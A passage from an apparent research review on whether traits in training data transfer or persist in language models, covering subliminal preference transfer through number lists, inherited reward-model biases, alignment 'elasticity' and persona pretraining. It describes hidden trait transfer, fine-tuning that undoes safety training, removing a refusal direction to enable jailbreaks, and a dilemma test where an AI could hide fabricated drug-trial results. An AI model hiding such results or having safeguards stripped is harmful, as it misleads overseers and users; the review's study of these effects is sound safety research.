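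If subliminal learning depended on LoRA, it would not happen in pretraining on web text, because pretraining changes all of a model's weights. Feng and colleagues tested this dependence in a November 2026 paper. They argue that Nief and colleagues compared different ranks at the same learning rate, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, students trained at the lowest ranks picked up the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank 1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained.

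But with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so transfer doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA greatly reduces the data needed. Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the preference is a simple way for a student to fit the teacher's data. A student that can change many weights may instead memorise a small set of lists, but this gets harder as the number of different lists grows.

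Repeating the same lists had less effect than adding new ones. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, students trained at high ranks still showed a weaker preference than those trained on 25,800 lists for two passes. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found something similar when they taught a student mathematics from the answers of a teacher with a favourite animal. Using fewer distinct examples, each repeated more often, reduced the transfer of the preference but kept the gains in mathematics. A thousand different pages from one model may therefore transfer more of its preferences than a thousand copies of one page would, and removing duplicates from a corpus would not prevent the transfer.

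Feng and colleagues' main comparisons use the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their results show what can happen more than what usually happens. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the context in which the student is tested. In one case, the untrained model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Feng and colleagues left this objection unanswered. They used the same default system prompt in training and testing, so their experiments don't show whether more data would make the preference less dependent on context.

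The dispute also complicates the search for safeguards, because a precaution against one unwanted effect of fine-tuning could make another worse. Soligo and colleagues kept misalignment narrow by penalizing departures from the original model. In a related experiment on hidden preferences, Feng and colleagues found that a stronger penalty of this general kind increased the transfer of those preferences.

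### Skills as well as preferences

Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, but some skills can also pass through unrelated text. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. It then answered 11,000 ordinary requests, and the researchers removed any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent on the counting task. A control student, trained on answers from the original model, scored 26.6 per cent. In a second version, the researchers trained fewer parts of the teacher and student networks, and the student reached 59.8 per cent.

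The best steering vector the team found raised accuracy to only 48.8 per cent, so Blank and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, at least for skills.

The student could already count letters, though unreliably, so Dubiński and colleagues also tried a skill that no model could have learned in pretraining. They created a small neural network with random weights and trained the teacher to predict its outputs. The student learned part of this skill from unrelated text, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens. When it trained on the text alone, it learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions were no better than always guessing the average.

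Model-written web pages contain the words a model chose but not the probabilities of the alternatives, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that a new skill would pass unnoticed through ordinary web text. The experiment also tested whether a student model could acquire its teacher's skill, not whether either model could reason beyond what it had learned.

### Text from many different models

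About a quarter of web pages may now contain AI text, but that text comes from many models. Dubiński and colleagues note that the preference for owls in Cloud and colleagues' work did not transfer between base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between base models.

Draganov and colleagues (2026) found clearer transfer between models when the teacher answered ordinary requests instead of continuing number lists. They had filtered out answers that referred to the teacher's favourite subject, such as the United Kingdom. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and other models could often identify by reading. A different model could learn from those traces in the usual way, because they are part of the text's meaning.

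Mixing sources also weakens hidden signals. Prasanna and colleagues cite a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that combining data from teachers with different biases inhibits the transfer, and Hu and colleagues found that a trait weakens as unrelated data dilute the teacher's output. Suppose that a quarter of a corpus is AI text and that ten models wrote equal shares of it, so that each wrote 2.5 per cent of the corpus. In the argument from shared weights, a student's first step is the average of the steps that each text would cause, so each model would contribute only about 2.5 per cent of the total influence. Even then, a model's text would move the student towards that model only if the two had started from the same weights.

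A developer who pretrains a new model normally starts from new random weights, so hidden transfer from a mixed web crawl is probably weak. But none of these experiments tested pretraining on such a mixture, and Feng and colleagues' results show that an effect missing from a small dataset can appear in a larger one. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own output or that of a close relative. Many of the chain experiments described earlier involved this kind of fine-tuning, so such chains may pass on dispositions more readily than web data does.

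A model can learn traits that are visible in its training text even if it doesn't share weights with the model that wrote the text. If models from many companies flatter their users or favour the same opinions, mixing their output will not cancel those tendencies, and a new model can learn them as it would from human writing.

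## Whether later training removes what earlier data instilled

A trait that a model learned from its data can last through later training in three ways. It may survive ordinary post-training, which mostly concerns other things. It may survive training meant to remove it, such as training a model that insults people on thousands of polite answers. Or it may seem to disappear and then return after more fine-tuning or with an unusual prompt. In an early example of the third, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further training made language models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but they could still produce it when given a prompt to continue.

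### Reward models built on different base models

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on people's preferences between answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward model also keeps preferences from the original model.

Researchers examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing. The researchers then compared the ranks of words from two lists that psychologists use, one for agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and one for communion, or relationships ("love", "friends").

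Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart. The two families still had a lot in common. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

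The difference existed before preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the pretrained versions of two small Gemma and Llama models assigned to these words.

To see how much preference data would remove the gap, the team trained their own reward models on the instruction-tuned versions of those two models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third or so of training and never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap. Even 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on Gemma or Llama. Another group's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve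 some of the original model's abilities and may also have preserved its preferences.

A preference inherited from the base model can affect the finished assistant twice, because reinforcement learning combines the base model's probabilities with the reward, and the reward model may come from the same base. Suppose a base model is 1.5 times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love". With a neutral reward model, the assistant would answer "freedom" in 60 per cent of the cases where it gives one of these two answers. If the reward model inherits the preference and doubles the odds, the share rises to 75 per cent.

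This is good evidence that preferences can survive training on other people's judgements. But the preference pairs weren't chosen to change how the models value agency or communion, so the experiment doesn't show whether targeted training would have worked faster. The experiment also used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might have had a different effect. Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their pretraining text, so the comparison can't show which data produced the preferences, let alone whether those data were derivative.

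### Why a model might revert

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason for such persistence, which they call elasticity. They argue that further fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards the behaviour it learned from the largest body of data, usually the pretraining corpus.

Their argument treats a language model as a program that compresses text. A word with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode and one with a probability of 1/2 takes only one, so better prediction means better compression. Suppose that a model of limited size has to compress a large pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ and a few new data D₃. Ji and colleagues prove that, as D₃ grows, the model's fit to the two older sets changes at very different rates:

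rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate of change for D₁

Olmo 3's pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as its post-training. If we ignore the constant, new data would therefore disturb what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further.

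The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats the three datasets as one mixture, so it does not account for the order of training. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and often uses only the new data, which may give recent examples a disproportionately large influence for their number.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama models and saved copies at three points. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training loss was lower when later copies learned from earlier ones in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096, but the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

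In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began, then levelled off at a lower point. The initial drop was faster in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining data (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

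A large amount of fine-tuning therefore didn't protect these models against a small amount in the opposite direction. But the negative examples taught the opposite trait directly, so the result is better evidence that people can easily reverse fine-tuning than that a model returns to its pretraining values on its own.

### The same material at different stages

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) study the order of training. They had a model write first-person reflections on about a tenth of their pretraining documents, guided by a constitution with 35 articles on matters such as honesty and autonomy. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 per cent of a 500-billion-token corpus.

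One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both. Two others were not trained on the reflections, and one of these was also not trained on documents classed as harmful. All five then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

The researchers used three measures:

- **Following the constitution.** Each of 678 questions offers four actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. The model doesn't see the constitution during the test.
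- **Moral dilemmas.** The model chooses between two actions, and the score is how often it picks a risky one. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them to keep the drug available.
- **Jailbreaks.** Eight sets of prompts try to make the model comply with harmful requests.

The model with reflections throughout pretraining scored 66.7 per cent on the constitution questions, against the ordinary model's 55.2 per cent. The table shows its advantage, in percentage points, on the hardest of these questions and on the dilemmas. It also includes results from a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

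| Compared with | Hard constitution questions, small model | Hard constitution questions, large model | Dilemmas, small model | Dilemmas, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections only in midtraining | 7 | 14 | 4 | 19 |
| No reflections | 6 | 18 | 2 | 18 |

Jailbreaks gave a different result. Reflections in midtraining alone protected the model at least as well as reflections throughout pretraining.

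Post-training made the differences between the models larger. Before it, the model with early reflections scored 52.1 per cent on the constitution questions and the ordinary model scored 49.3, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points, so testing only the base models would have missed most of the effect.

But the post-training was unusual because the model that had written the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers in the conversations, following the same constitution. When the researchers used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the special benefit of early reflections on the dilemmas did not appear. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training has to connect the assistant to the persona from pretraining. A trait can therefore remain in a network without affecting the assistant users talk to.

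Another test shows more directly that some effect of the early data survived later training. The assistant's answers normally cite articles of the constitution. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, then checked whether the models still cited it. The model trained on early reflections cited it at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model, whose training had never included the article, did not cite it at all.

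The team also trained the finished assistants on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. All of them then did worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, but those with early reflections still did better than the others. Every model also became easier to jailbreak. On one set of plainly harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought the rate back to about 2 per cent.

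The experiment has one training run per condition, and its confidence intervals don't cover variation between runs. The conditions also differed in more than timing. The midtraining stage with reflections took almost three times as many steps as the ordinary one, and during that stage the model learned to predict the reflections but not the documents around them.

Other studies of timing broadly support early exposure. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models better retained what they had learned in post-training if some of the same data had appeared in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviours from pretraining were harder to remove through post-training than the reverse. But the very beginning of pretraining may not be the best time to start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During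 Pretraining?* (2026) tested models after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. With standard sampling, models were safest when safety data was introduced after roughly 20 per cent of pretraining. With SafeBeam, a different way of generating text, starting at the beginning worked best.

### Compassion that faded

*Alignment midtraining for animals* found that the effects of earlier training persisted much less. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, on about 2,500 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. The table shows their scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, which another language model graded.

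| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The paper concludes that document training is more robust to later fine-tuning, but in these results its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples. The copy trained on documents also learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the copy trained on questions and answers learned from 0.19 million, because only the answers counted in its training. With 27 times as much material, the documents might have done better in any format.

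A gap of zero doesn't prove that the compassion was gone, either. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, although the examples didn't concern animals, so the test probably also measures how well a model answers questions. A third copy of the model, with the later training but no animal data, would have shown whether the other two were still above normal. A separate experiment came closer to this control by comparing models trained on the animal documents with models trained on documents about urban density. The models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people, and the difference remained after instruction training.

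In an experiment starting from the base model, fine-tuning on ordinary examples greatly reduced compassion scores, but reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not.

### Toxic data that made toxicity easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where including insults in pretraining helped produce a polite model, which would be surprising if early data were simply hard to undo. They trained Olmo models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text (C4), plus posts from the forum 4chan that made up 0 to 25 per cent of the total. They trained each version twice.

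Training on more 4chan data made the base models more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on some 4chan data became less toxic than those trained on none. Beyond a certain amount, more 4chan data made the steered models more toxic again.

The proposed explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. Networks represent many concepts as directions in their internal activity, and they have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other:

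entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of slang, compared with 0.2 units if the overlap is 0.2. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, adding data about a rare concept reduced that concept's entanglement with others.

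The evidence from the Olmo models supports the same conclusion, although the effect inside the network was small. A simple classifier applied to the network's activity detected toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the model trained without it, by about one percentage point on average. Of the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the model trained with 4chan data, compared with about 6 in the other.

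Steering changes a network's activity while it generates text but not its weights, so this experiment shows that toxicity became easier to suppress, not that it was erased. An attacker could turn the steering off or reverse it. Minder and colleagues raise a similar concern about good behaviour, suggesting that a clearer representation of harm may also be easier to exploit. When they removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, all their models became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those trained on reflections lost the most protection.

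### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the amount of earlier data. Minder and colleagues' reflections contained about 2.7 billion tokens, nearly 20 times as many as the post-training conversations. The animal documents contained only 5 million, added to a model Meta had already trained on trillions. If elasticity is right, those documents correspond to the small alignment set, and unrelated fine-tuning should quickly disturb what the model learned from them.

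Amount can't be the whole explanation, because the midtraining model was trained on the same reflections and did not improve on the dilemmas. Stage seems to matter too, though not always in the same way. Tice and colleagues found that their positive documents still had a clear effect after post-training. The animal researchers suggest that their own results differ because Tice and colleagues started from base models. But ordinary fine-tuning also reduced compassion in the animal researchers' own experiment with a base model. Tice and colleagues also used far more documents, which is at least as plausible an explanation.

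Most of the evidence for persistence comes from later training that did not target the trait. For example, the attempts to repair Llama after training on junk posts used general instructions and web text. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 per cent. Including any such examples made jailbreaks much less successful, but scores on the constitution questions and dilemmas hardly changed. The examples were about harmful requests, so this result shows that they were a poor way to teach broader values, but it does not show that post-training cannot teach them. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, by contrast, a small number of examples aimed at a trait changed it quickly.

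The effect of model size is uncertain. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma in their preference for "freedom" or "love" generally grew with size, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues found that the benefit of early reflections also grew in larger models, but they increased the amount of text at the same time, so the growth can't be attributed to size alone. OpenAI's midtraining experiment with a more capable model suggests the opposite, since most of the effect disappeared in realistic tests, but it didn't cover traits learned over the whole of pretraining.

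None of these studies takes base models trained on original text and base models trained on derivative text, then gives both increasing amounts of the same post-training to see whether the gap between them closes. Such a test would need one version with post-training examples that target the trait being measured and another with unrelated examples. It would also need a final round of fine-tuning to see whether a trait that had disappeared comes back. Building a reward model from each base model would show whether the corpus influences the reward model as well as the assistant.

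The animal study needs to be repeated with equal numbers of relevant tokens, and the reflections need to be tested with the long reinforcement learning that commercial models receive. There is even less evidence about novel reasoning. Akter and colleagues found a lasting advantage from early reasoning data, but measured it only on problems with known answers. It is still unknown whether post-training could restore a rare method of proof that a repetitive corpus had left out.
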